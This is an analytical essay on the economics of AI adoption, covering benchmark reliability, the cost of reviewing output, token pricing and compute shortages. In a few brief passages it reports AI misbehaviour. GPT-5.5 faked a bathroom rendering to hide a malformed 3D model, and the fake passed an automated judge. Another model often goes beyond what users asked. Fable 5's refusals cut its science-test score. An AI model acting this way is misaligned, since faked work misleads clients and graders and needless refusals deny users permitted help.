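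Scores on Agents' Last Exam, another test of multi-step professional work, give some idea of how fast models are improving. In June, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI. On Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* leaderboard, which appears to use the exam's 122 public tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9% and scores 77.4% with partial credit. If a pass earns full marks, it averages about 58% on the tasks it fails. A client who needs a finished product may get little from work that scores 58%, so use can lag far behind scores and then rise quickly.

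Safeguards can also make a model unreliable, even on questions it could answer correctly. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when a weaker model answered the questions Fable 5 refused, but 56% when refusals were counted as failures.

### What does it cost to check the work?

The net-value rule for handing over a task includes the cost of checking. For work where somebody reviews every output in full, the rule can be put in terms of time. Let T be the time the job takes by hand, r the time needed to review the model's version, and p the chance that it is right. If the reviewer catches every error and redoes the failures from scratch, the person spends r on every job and T on a fraction 1 − p of them, so

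time saved per job = pT − r

If a model gets an hour-long job right nine times in ten, a person who checks every result and redoes the failures spends an average of six minutes per job on the redoing. The model therefore saves 44 minutes per job if each check takes 10 minutes, four if it takes 50, and nothing if it takes 54. Checking a legal memo properly means reading the cases it cites, which can take nearly as long as writing the memo.

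Better reliability saves little time if the review stays the same. With a 50-minute review, raising p from 90% to 99% increases the saving from four minutes to about nine. The larger gain comes when the firm trusts the model enough to review only some of the work. If it checks one output in ten, it saves about 55 minutes per job, and just under 1% of the outputs go out wrong. With the 90% model, the same checks would let through 9%, which few firms would accept for anything important.

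*Explain Your Code* (2026) describes a university course that reorganised checking in a similar way. An AI system gave 247 programming students oral examinations about their own code, in 546 sittings. No staff were in the room, and nobody reviewed a grade before it was recorded. Students who disagreed could appeal to a teaching assistant, who read the transcript and the code. There were 23 appeals over 461 grades, 13 of them from a single recurring error. Running the system took an assistant about 40 hours over the semester, plus two or three hours per exercise to review the topics, while the examining alone would have taken a person about 146 hours. Appeals take little staff time because the students do most of the checking. But students have no reason to report a grade that is too high, so the appeal rate reflects only some of the errors.

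One option is to have another model do the checking. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it on older models so that its overall pass rate matched the human evaluators'. On newer models, it passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people passed 8.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was malformed. Detecting this would have required opening the 3D model in the right software, which is one of the things agents are worst at. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for tracking progress, but a client can't rely on it to decide whether to accept a particular drawing.

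Automatic tests of code have a similar weakness. Human maintainers rejected about half of the code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software problems, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*. The rejected changes were of poor quality or broke the project's conventions. Maintainers also reject some changes written by people, so the models aren't to blame for all of these rejections.

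If the person who uses the model doesn't check its work, somebody else may have to. In a 2025 survey by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab, 40% of 1,150 US workers said that in the previous month they had received low-quality AI-generated work that they or a colleague had to redo. Jones reported that the two organisations estimated the loss at $9 million a year for a workforce of 10,000. Models have improved since then, but a sender who saves an hour still has little reason to worry about the recipient's time.

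Clients could still lose money by giving whole freelance projects to AI. The average project in the Remote Labor Index was worth $600, so a 15.8% chance of success is worth about $95. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project, and a run that used all of it would lose money on average, even before the cost of checking the result. A client who could identify suitable projects in advance would do better.

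### Do the models make skilled people faster?

A model that can't finish a job alone may still speed up the person doing it. In METR's first randomised trial of this, published in July 2025, 16 experienced open-source programmers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI allowed or forbidden at random for each task. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but tasks took them 19% longer with it. The trial is now mostly of historical interest, since its models dated from early 2025. Programmers working on code they know intimately also have less to gain from help than most people.

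METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, suggested instead that AI saved programmers time. Programmers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, though neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect. A growing number of programmers did not want to work without AI, so they stayed out of the trial or withheld tasks they wanted to use it for. That probably made the measured benefit smaller than the real one.

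METR's newest trial compares two models instead of comparing AI with no AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the pilot, in which METR randomly assigned people to Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, models released about four months apart. Participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further, run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

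Only the model changed, so capability evidently still mattered for this task. But the pilot covered a single task, with a result anyone can check with a stopwatch, so it can't show how much a better model helps when someone has to read forty pages to find out whether the output is right.

### For which work is capability no longer the limit?

Many users of the newest models think capability is no longer the problem for much of what they do. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, used more than 20 billion tokens of GPT-6 Astra on practical tasks and called it one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, writes in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. Mollick still finds important gaps, but they are no longer mainly simple errors or invented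 facts. Both had access before the public launch and are unusually skilled users, so their experience is a better guide to what the models can do than to what an average office will get from them.

If people can use a stronger model but choose a weaker one, they probably don't need more capability for that task. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most tasks and smaller models for simple sorting. Many OpenAI employees turn first to Sol, the company's everyday model, for both technical and non-technical work.

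In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, test chip design, biology, finance and other fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most. They left fields such as government and real estate out of their benchmark because many tasks are already not worth the price of Fable 5.2.

Use can also rise quickly once a model is good enough. Epoch partly automated its basic chart-making after Fable 5.1 passed the test, and made it part of daily work. Capability was therefore the limit until that point, although people sometimes cite this kind of uptake as proof that it isn't. But Epoch is an unusually willing adopter, and its staff could check a chart in seconds. The clerical workers surveyed by Bick and colleagues are a better test of whether use follows capability in ordinary workplaces,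 and far fewer of them use AI than the ratings predict.

I think limited capability explains little of why AI goes unused in short written work. Ordinary models have been good enough for some time at drafting letters, summarising documents and sorting messages, and a person can check the result quickly. Much the same is true of small programming jobs with good tests. When people don't use AI for these tasks, a stronger model is unlikely to change their minds.

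The evidence that capability limits deployment is much stronger when the client wants a finished project. Most architectural drawings, animations and research articles in these tests were not acceptable, despite generous computing budgets and no restrictions on who could use the result. On open-ended work, even a more intelligent model may misjudge what the user wanted. Mowshowitz makes this complaint in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* about GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but often goes beyond what the user asked for.

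Work in which errors are serious falls between these cases. A model may draft a prescription or a tax return correctly 99 times in 100, but a professional would still have to check every draft because nobody knows which one is wrong. Higher average scores will not remove the need for that review unless the remaining errors become rare enough to tolerate or the model gets better at identifying the cases it is likely to get wrong.

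## When is a model too expensive to use?

A model can be good enough for a job and still cost more to run than the job is worth. The cost depends on the price per token and the number of tokens the job takes. Google's prices for a million output tokens range from 40 cents to $20. A short question may take a few hundred tokens, while an agent can use millions on a single task.

### Where the cost comes from

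A model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the input, which is all available from the start, so the chips can work on thousands of tokens together. During decoding, it produces its answer one token at a time and must finish each token before it can begin the next.

Decoding is expensive mainly because the chip has to read the model's parameters out of its memory for each new token, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Providers spread this cost by batching, where the chip reads the parameters once to produce the next token for many users.

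Long conversations make batching harder. A model's context is the input plus the model's own output so far. The chip stores intermediate results for every token of context, known as the key-value cache, and reads them again for each new token. This cache takes up memory that could otherwise hold other users' conversations.

In a hypothetical example, a model's parameters fill 100 gigabytes. The model runs on a chip that has 200 gigabytes of memory, reads 5,000 gigabytes a second and costs $3 an hour to rent. Each token of context takes up 100 kilobytes.

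| Users sharing the chip (invented) | Data read per step | Output per second, all users | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short chat | 100 GB | 50 tokens | $17 |
| 50 chats with 1,000 tokens of context each | 105 GB | 2,400 tokens | $0.35 |
| 9 conversations with 100,000 tokens of context each | 190 GB | 240 tokens | $3.50 |

The nine long conversations nearly fill the chip's memory, and each token of their output costs ten times as much as one from the short chats. A model twice the size would leave no room for users' conversations, so the provider would have to spread it over several chips.

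Prices partly follow these costs. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists output from Gemini 4 Argon, a model for long and difficult tasks, at five times the price of input per token. For the older Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google charges twice as much for input and 50% more for output once a request exceeds 200,000 tokens. But Argon's prices per token are the same for requests of any length, so a price list is only a rough guide to what the provider spends.

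If a request begins with the same text as a recent one, the provider can reuse the stored results and skip most of the prefill. Google charges 5% of the normal input price for text that Argon has cached in this way. But storage isn't always free. According to Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026), keeping a million tokens in a customer-created cache for Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $4.50 an hour, which is more than processing the same text twice without a cache, at $2 each time.

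Google charges for reasoning tokens as output, the most expensive part of the bill, even if the user never sees them. A short answer to a hard question can therefore cost as much as a long report. Running agents in parallel multiplies the whole bill, because each agent processes its own context and generates its own reasoning.

### What does one agent task cost?

Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to finish a task, such as fixing a bug in a company's software. It starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds about 2,000 more. It resends the whole context at every step, so the input adds up to about 2 million tokens, although fewer than 100,000 are new. The rest, about 95%, can come from the cache. The agent also writes 100,000 tokens, mostly reasoning that it doesn't carry into later steps.

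Digital Trends reported that Google put Argon on general sale in October at introductory prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Both prices have doubled since the introductory offer ended on November 30.

| | Tokens | Cost until November 30 | Cost now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 1,900,000 | $0.19 | $0.38 |
| New input | 100,000 | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Output and reasoning | 100,000 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
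| **One attempt** | | **$1.39** | **$2.78** |
| **Per completed task, at 50% success** | | **$2.78** | **$5.56** |

Output makes up about 5% of the tokens but 72% of the cost. An attempt would have cost $5 at the introductory price without caching.

The 95% is a little optimistic. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of models, agents using recently launched models get 88% of their tokens from the cache, according to OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* (2026), written by OpenRouter's head of insights. At that rate, an attempt costs $3.31.

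Speed also affects the price. Google charges half its standard price for work that can wait, which brings an attempt back to $1.39, and 1.8 times the standard price for priority service, which raises it to $5.

A human software engineer costs at least $120 an hour, according to a chart from METR's tests in the philosopher Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* At that rate, the $5.56 of inference for a completed task would pay for less than three minutes of the engineer's time, or less than 5% of the wage for a task that would take the engineer an hour.

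Checking the attempts costs far more than the tokens. If the engineer spends ten minutes checking each attempt, and a success takes two attempts on average, each success requires $40 of the engineer's time. A 10% discount on tokens would save 56 cents per success, while shortening each check by one minute would save $4.

Running four agents at once would cost $11.12, even if the first would have been enough. If the agents succeed or fail independently, at least one succeeds 94% of the time, so a completed task costs about $11.86. That is more than twice the cost of running one agent at a time and retrying only after a failure. The customer gets the result sooner but still has to identify which attempt is right.

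### Prices fall while the best models get more expensive

The price of a given level of performance has fallen quickly. Epoch AI tracked the lowest price of matching scores that leading models had reached on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year, and across all the scores the yearly factor ranged from 9 to 900. The data cover April 2023 to March 2025, and the fastest falls came in the final year of that period.

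Epoch AI now has doubts about that series, because comparing prices per token misses the extra tokens that reasoning models use, and because models may have trained on material similar to the benchmark questions. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates a much lower rate of 5 to 10 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found the same range using benchmark data.

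The cost of reaching a given level of performance can fall even while token prices rise. In one of Epoch AI's examples, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 could do it with about 5 million. Its tokens were roughly three times as expensive, but the total cost fell to a third.

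Prices per token fall more slowly than the price of a given level of performance. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models, or fall by 47% and 36% a year. A buyer who stays in the same tier also gets better models over time.

The most capable models have become more expensive. Gemini 2.5 Pro costs $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, its successor Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $2 and $12, and Argon now costs $4 and $20. OpenAI charges twice as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol.

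People also give newer models bigger jobs. Kimi K3, an open-weight model for long agent tasks, uses about twelve times as many tokens per request as Kimi K2.5, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). On OpenRouter, agents began using more tokens than people in February, and by late September they used about seven times as many.

On OpenRouter, the average price paid for a million tokens fell from 77 cents to 14 cents between January 2025 and late September 2026, while weekly volume rose from half a trillion tokens to 164 trillion. Multiplying price by volume suggests that weekly spending grew about sixtyfold.

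### Do longer tasks cost more per hour of work?

Ord argued in December 2025 that the best AI agents might be getting less cost-competitive with people even as they took on longer tasks. METR's time horizons don't account for the cost of the runs. By Ord's figures, models grew 4,000-fold in size over seven years, and the number of tokens they generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. Efficiency gains offset some of the added cost, but perhaps not enough to keep agents competitive.

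Ord calculates a model's hourly cost by dividing the cost of an attempt at a task that the model completes half the time by the hours a person would need for that task. He used METR's published chart of what several models could do at different budgets to find each model's lowest hourly cost. These ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3.

The cost rose steeply near the limit of what each model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks, nearly three times the engineer's rate, and half of its attempts at them failed.

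To see how steep this is, suppose that the cost of an attempt grows as

cost ∝ Hᵃ

where H is the time that a person would need. If a is 1, the hourly cost stays the same however long the task. GPT-5's cost rose from about $10 for 45 minutes to $240 for two hours, which gives an a of about 3.3. At that rate, doubling the length of a task multiplies its cost by ten.

Resending the context explains little of the increase. If the hypothetical agent took 80 steps instead of 40, its input would be 3.6 times as large, but because most of that input comes from the cache, the bill would be only 2.2 times as large, which corresponds to an exponent a of about 1.15. Most of the rise for GPT-5 probably comes from using more and more tokens on tasks it can barely do.

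Ord cautions that the chart includes only a few models, that METR may have overestimated the prices of OpenAI's models, and that some models did not give their answers until the last moment, which distorts their curves. Ord therefore calls the chart only moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that bigger tasks take more work, whoever does them. An agent that spends ten times as much on a task that would take a person ten times as long is no less competitive. Ord's hourly cost already accounts for this, so the disagreement is about how the ratio of AI cost to human cost has changed. Redwood Research suspects that during 2025 models mostly learned to do longer tasks at the same fraction of human cost, but its charts use invented data. It also expects diminishing returns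 near a model's limits. In some easily checked work, eight times the compute might only double the length of task a model can do, so compute would grow with the cube of task length (a = 3).

Epoch AI replies that high costs don't last. The models Ord considered were all among the best available when they came out, and the cost of matching them falls afterwards. In Epoch AI's hypothetical example, reproducing the web interface of a complicated economic model costs $50,000 with the first AI that can do it. If costs fall tenfold a year, the same task costs $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. Epoch AI adds that the decline may slow, because a very small model may never be a good agent, and that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle.

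A new ability may be too expensive to use at first and affordable later, in which case cost delays its use but doesn't prevent it. If an agent costs ten times what a task is worth, and its cost falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, it would break even in 12 to 17 months. Forecasts that use METR's time horizons to predict when companies will automate a task should allow for that delay.

METR has since proposed the expenditure horizon, a measure of the point at which people become cheaper than AI models. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, which used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that human contributors spent about 16 hours on each 1% gain in speed, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six models up to $10,000 per run.

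The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and above that a human was the better investment in every case. Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. More spending brought the agents little further improvement, so the price of tokens was not really the obstacle. The current figure could be much higher, because the models started from a version that people had already optimised heavily and METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5.

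### How buyers respond to price

Businesses that use Claude through its API seem to care more about what a task is worth than what it costs. For the September 2025 edition of the Economic Index, Appel and colleagues matched a million API transcripts to O\*NET tasks and found that the more expensive tasks were more common. Computing tasks cost over 50% more than sales tasks yet accounted for 44% of the traffic.

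Programming takes a lot of tokens but is also valuable, so heavy use of an expensive task doesn't mean that high prices attract customers. Appel and colleagues compared tasks within the same broad occupational group and adjusted for how people worked with Claude. They found that a 1% higher cost was associated with 0.29% less use. If that relationship is causal, cutting the cost of a task by 10% would increase its use by about 3% and reduce total spending on it by about 7%.

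That estimate probably understates the effect of price, because tasks too expensive for anyone to automate never appear in the logs. The figures also compare one task with another, which Appel and colleagues note is different from measuring how customers would react to a competitor's prices.

Customers react much more strongly to price when they can choose between models. Vercel sells developers access to hundreds of models through its AI Gateway. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports that open-weight models handled 56% of the gateway's tokens in August 2026, up from 13% in April, but received only 14% of spending. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* reports that by September they handled more than 71% of tokens and received about 23% of spending. In both August and September, the average token from a closed model cost about eight times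 as much as one from an open-weight model.

Vercel's data cover only its own customers, who can change models by editing one line of code. A company with an annual contract is likely to switch more slowly. Vercel also values every request at the list price, so its spending figures leave out private discounts. The split is similar at OpenRouter, which also sells access to models. Open-weight models account for about 60% of tokens there and 26% of spending.

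Much of the recent fall in average prices comes from customers switching to cheaper models rather than from price cuts. The average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell 13.6% in July, but it would have stayed almost flat if customers had kept June's mix of models. Three quarters of the larger teams moved at least a tenth of their usage to different models.

Some teams moved to more expensive models. A quarter of those teams paid at least 20% more per token than in June. In May, the average price on Vercel's gateway had risen by almost 20% while volume grew by 20%, according to the company's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). Two days after GPT-6 Astra arrived on the gateway, at twice the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, it accounted for a third of all spending on OpenAI's models.

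Fable 5's share of gateway spending fell from 13.2% in July to 4.9% in August, after Anthropic released Opus 5 at about half the price per token. Nine out of ten teams that had been using Fable 5 cut back, and more of them switched to Opus 5 than to any other model. These teams seem to have been paying for more capability than they needed.

US businesses as a whole are also economising. Fortune (2026) reported that the effective price they paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents, according to Ramp, which handles companies' spending. Between early August and September, the leading models' share of use fell from 53% to 45%. The top 1% of spenders, who provide about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. If price had been holding these companies back, cheaper tokens would probably have increased their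 spending.

Argon's price rise on December 1 should be a cleaner test than any of these, because the price doubled overnight while the model stayed the same. But some customers will have seen the increase coming and moved away early.

### Which uses does cost rule out?

Inference cost hardly limits the use of models for skilled work that a person would otherwise do. Puter estimates that writing 30 articles a month with Argon costs $2.64 at current prices, or about 9 cents an article. That is negligible for a publisher that pays writers, and the worked example's $5.56 per completed task is negligible for most employers of programmers. If they don't use a model for such work, the price of tokens is probably not the reason.

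Price matters much more when each use earns very little. For a free app whose users each send 30 messages a month, Puter calculates a monthly cost of 30 cents per user on Argon and about 2 cents on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. An app that earns 10 cents per user a month from advertising could afford only the cheaper model.

The same applies to sorting messages. Labelling a 500-token message with Argon costs about 4 cents if the model writes 1,900 tokens of reasoning first, so a label worth three cents would lose money. Flash-Lite could produce the label without reasoning for about a hundredth of a cent. Price therefore rules out the strongest models for this work, but not cheaper ones like Flash-Lite.

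Developers are moving classification, scoring and selection tasks to specialised models. Jev, from TypeSafe AI, only chooses among answers the developer has set in advance. Within two weeks of its release, 35% of paying teams on Vercel's gateway had used it, according to Cadena 3's *Jev se convierte en el modelo de IA más adoptado de Vercel* (2026). Clubic reported in *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines* that models that classify, score or choose now handle almost a third of the gateway's requests.

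Agents that run all the time can be expensive even when each run is cheap. If a firm ran Argon on a task the size of the 40-step example every ten minutes, day and night, it would pay about $400 a day, or $146,000 a year. That might be worthwhile for monitoring a bank's payments but not for tidying a small firm's inbox. A firm could use a cheaper model for routine checks and Argon only for unusual cases.

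A model's cost is harder to justify where wages are low. For someone earning $5 an hour, $5.56 is more than an hour's pay. In Anthropic's August 2025 data, India used Claude at 0.27 times the rate expected from its working-age population, and Singapore at 4.6 times. The two countries differ in many other ways, so price can explain only part of this gap.

Cost also seriously limits the use of agents on the hardest tasks they can do, because each success may take many failed attempts or very long reasoning. Based on the figures for GPT-5, even a tenfold price cut would only double the length of task a customer could afford. A more capable model might help more, because the same task would be well within its abilities.

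## Is there enough computing capacity to serve everyone who would pay?

A customer who can afford a model may still be unable to use it. When a provider has no chips free, it returns an error, slows down or caps each customer's usage. Scarcity and price are related, because a provider that charged enough would always have chips to spare. One way to tell them apart is to see whether the provider will sell a customer more at the full list price. If it won't, capacity is short, and otherwise the only obstacle is cost.

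### Why supply lags behind demand

Anthropic typically buys its computing 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Demand is hard to predict that far ahead. A company that orders enough for fivefold growth must turn away half of the demand if it grows tenfold, but if it orders too much, it has to pay for idle chips. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in 2025 and then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026.

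At a conference in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the range of computing capacity the company might need as a "cone of uncertainty", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. Amodei would rather lose some customers for a while than bankrupt the company by overestimating demand, Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* reported. Anthropic therefore accepted some risk of running short of capacity.

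The AI industry's suppliers are wary of adding capacity that might go unused. Lennart Heim told Scientific American that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, would go bankrupt if it built factories and they stood too empty. Memory makers lack clean-room space. Data centres also need electricity, often from gas turbines, and turbine makers are reluctant to expand after a decade of flat sales.

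Building data centres also takes time. Tom Brown, who runs computing at Anthropic, said in September that there was a "huge shortage of the power and labor" that AI needs. The developer TeraWulf had to compete with the Buffalo Bills' new football stadium for electricians while building a data centre for Anthropic in upstate New York. Anthropic now considers sites as small as 50 megawatts, and it would need 70 of those to match the 3.5 gigawatts it expects to have this year.

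Money was not the main obstacle in the summer. As evidence, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) cites the nearly $50 billion that investors lent for an Anthropic building programme announced when the company's annualised revenue was under $9 billion. They did so partly because Google and the chip company Broadcom agreed to cover some of the losses if the payments stopped. Smaller suppliers have since run into trouble. According to the analyst Nick Patience, Anthropic may end a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, which missed a lease deadline, and up to $44.6 billion of capacity from Nscale depends on financing that nobody has found yet.

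### How quickly can existing chips change hands?

A developer can also get computing by taking over chips that somebody else is using. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. That was equivalent to fewer than 4 million Nvidia H100 chips, out of roughly 12 to 16 million worldwide. The world total is uncertain because nobody knows how many chips had been sold but not yet installed.

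Google and Meta own about another third, though they use much of it for cloud customers and for recommending posts and advertisements. The rest includes capacity for smaller developers, open-weight models, and systems for images, biology and robotics.

Computing capacity can move between companies much faster than anyone can build it. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* promised Anthropic more than 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month. Epoch AI estimates that the site has the capacity of about 300,000 H100s and thinks Anthropic had the equivalent of at least a million at the end of 2025, so this one contract may have added up to 30%. The contract costs up to $15 billion a year, including part of a second data centre, which is more than Anthropic spent on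 all its computing in 2025.

Epoch AI also works out how long this could continue. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's supply, and their computing quadruples every year while the world total, which includes theirs, triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × 1.33ᵗ

The two companies would have 40% after about two and a half years and more than 80% after five. After that they could grow only as fast as the world adds computing capacity. But they would have to outbid other users long before then, and Epoch AI thinks they are the most likely reason rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% by May.

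Some owners of computing capacity may not want to sell it to a competitor. In October, many outlets reported that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were unwilling to give Anthropic all the capacity it wanted because they increasingly saw it as a competitor. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* traces this to The Wall Street Journal, which had seen a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing. The claim is therefore Anthropic's own, and the cloud companies might describe the negotiations differently. All three still supply Anthropic, under contracts worth about $276 billion in total.

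### Who gets the computing a company already has?

Most of Anthropic's computing does not serve customers. Tom's Hardware worked out the division for the first half of 2026 from the public version of the prospectus:

| Use of computing, January to June 2026 | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | 27% |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.64 billion | 7% |
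| Training, research and Anthropic's own use, at least | $5.93 billion | 66% |

The last two lines are estimates. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives $9.7 billion for research computing alone, more than the $8.95 billion total above. The $9.7 billion probably also includes other research costs, such as salaries.

Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". It treats its computing as one pool, shared by uses that include research and serving customers. If it moved a tenth of the pool from research to paying customers, it could serve over a third more of them. Each dollar spent on serving customers brought in almost seven dollars of revenue on average, so this would probably be very profitable in the short run. The shortage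 therefore results partly from Anthropic's choice to prioritize future models. A company that chose differently might soon have a worse model than its competitors and lose enough demand that it no longer had a shortage.

Demand also varies with the time of day, because customers mostly want answers during working hours, whereas training runs continuously. Suppose a provider can run 100,000 agents at once, and customers want 130,000 on a weekday morning and 50,000 at night. The provider has enough capacity for average demand but can't run 30,000 of the agents customers want in the morning.

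### The shortage of spring 2026

Agents use far more tokens than chats, and agent use grew quickly in early 2026. OpenAI's API handled 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and 15 billion by the end of March, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting.

In late March some heavy users of Claude used up their five-hour allowances in 20 minutes. Anthropic had begun to count usage more heavily during peak hours, 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays. It also doubled allowances outside those hours for a while, and it stopped subscribers from using their flat-rate plans to run some outside tools, such as the agent OpenClaw. In April GitHub put new limits on its coding assistant, Copilot, citing rapid growth and intensive use.

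Customers who paid for every token also could not always get the service they wanted. Claude's API was available 98.95% of the time over the 90 days to April 8, which means almost 23 hours of downtime, compared with 13 minutes at the 99.99% that established cloud providers usually achieve. David Hsu, the founder of the software company Retool, preferred Claude Opus 4.6 but moved to OpenAI because of the outages. Software faults can cause outages even when there are plenty of chips, so the 23 hours can't all be attributed to a shortage of computing capacity.

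OpenAI announced the end of Sora, its video app, partly to free computing capacity for coding and business tools. The app and website were to close on April 26 and the API in September. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI was shelving projects because it lacked the resources for them. Even people who would have paid more for Sora therefore lost access, though they could still buy a video model from another company.

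The rental market tightened at the same time. In April, the spot price, which customers without a long-term contract pay, was $4.08 an hour for one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, then its latest generation. That was up 48% from $2.75 two months earlier. CoreWeave, a large AI cloud company, had already raised its prices by more than 20% in late 2025 and now wanted smaller customers to sign up for three years instead of one.

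### How did the limits change after the spring?

On the day it announced the Colossus deal, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits in Claude Code, ended the peak-hour reductions there for individual subscribers, and let API customers send requests to its Opus models at a much higher rate. From May 13 it also raised the weekly limits in Claude Code by 50%, according to its *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*.

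Fable 5 stayed more tightly rationed. By July 12 OpenAI was temporarily lifting its five-hour limits, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted, but Anthropic still capped Fable 5 use at half the weekly limit. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, that cap remains in force and also covers the newer Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and these models use up the allowance faster than other Claude models.

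The 50% increase in Claude Code's weekly limits was supposed to end in July, but Anthropic extended it. On September 14, Anthropic replaced it with a permanent 25% increase. The company presented this as a rise, then added that it would reduce subscribers' current limits by 17%. The software developer Manton Reece (2026), who had to read the announcement several times, called it "actually bad news."

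Subscribers may still have been able to do more work than before. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5, released that month, costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5. If the limits count use roughly in proportion to cost, a subscriber who switched could do about 39% more tasks a week despite a 17% smaller allowance. Limits alone can therefore be a misleading measure of how much capacity customers have.

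On October 31, Infobae reported that Anthropic was removing the five-hour limit for verified subscribers to its $200 plan, now called Ultra. Their weekly limits stayed the same, so they can work for longer at a stretch but can't do more each week. According to Exame (2026), Anthropic offered subscribers a free reset of their limits on November 10 because faults had made Claude deduct too much usage from some accounts. Eligible subscribers to the $20 Pro plan also got a week of Fable at no extra charge.

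Customers still often complain about usage limits. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, 62% of companies using Claude said that limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. The question covered both capacity shortages and plan allowances, which companies can often pay to exceed. Some of the Claude users may also have been affected by the metering faults. The share that could not get more at any price must be smaller than 62%, but Claude's higher figure is consistent with the other signs that Anthropic is short of capacity.

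### What more capacity costs Anthropic

By November, Anthropic had committed about $895 billion to future spending, nearly all of it on computing, equipment leases and data centres. The payments run until 2045, and the company cannot cancel most of these commitments. About $70 billion falls due within 12 months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Its purchase commitments, which exclude leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $314 billion by November.

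These contracts did little for customers over the summer. Demand outgrew the capacity Anthropic had booked, so it bought $5 billion of short-term computing at much higher prices. That expense and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations contributed to an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Without the charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, even with the expensive computing.

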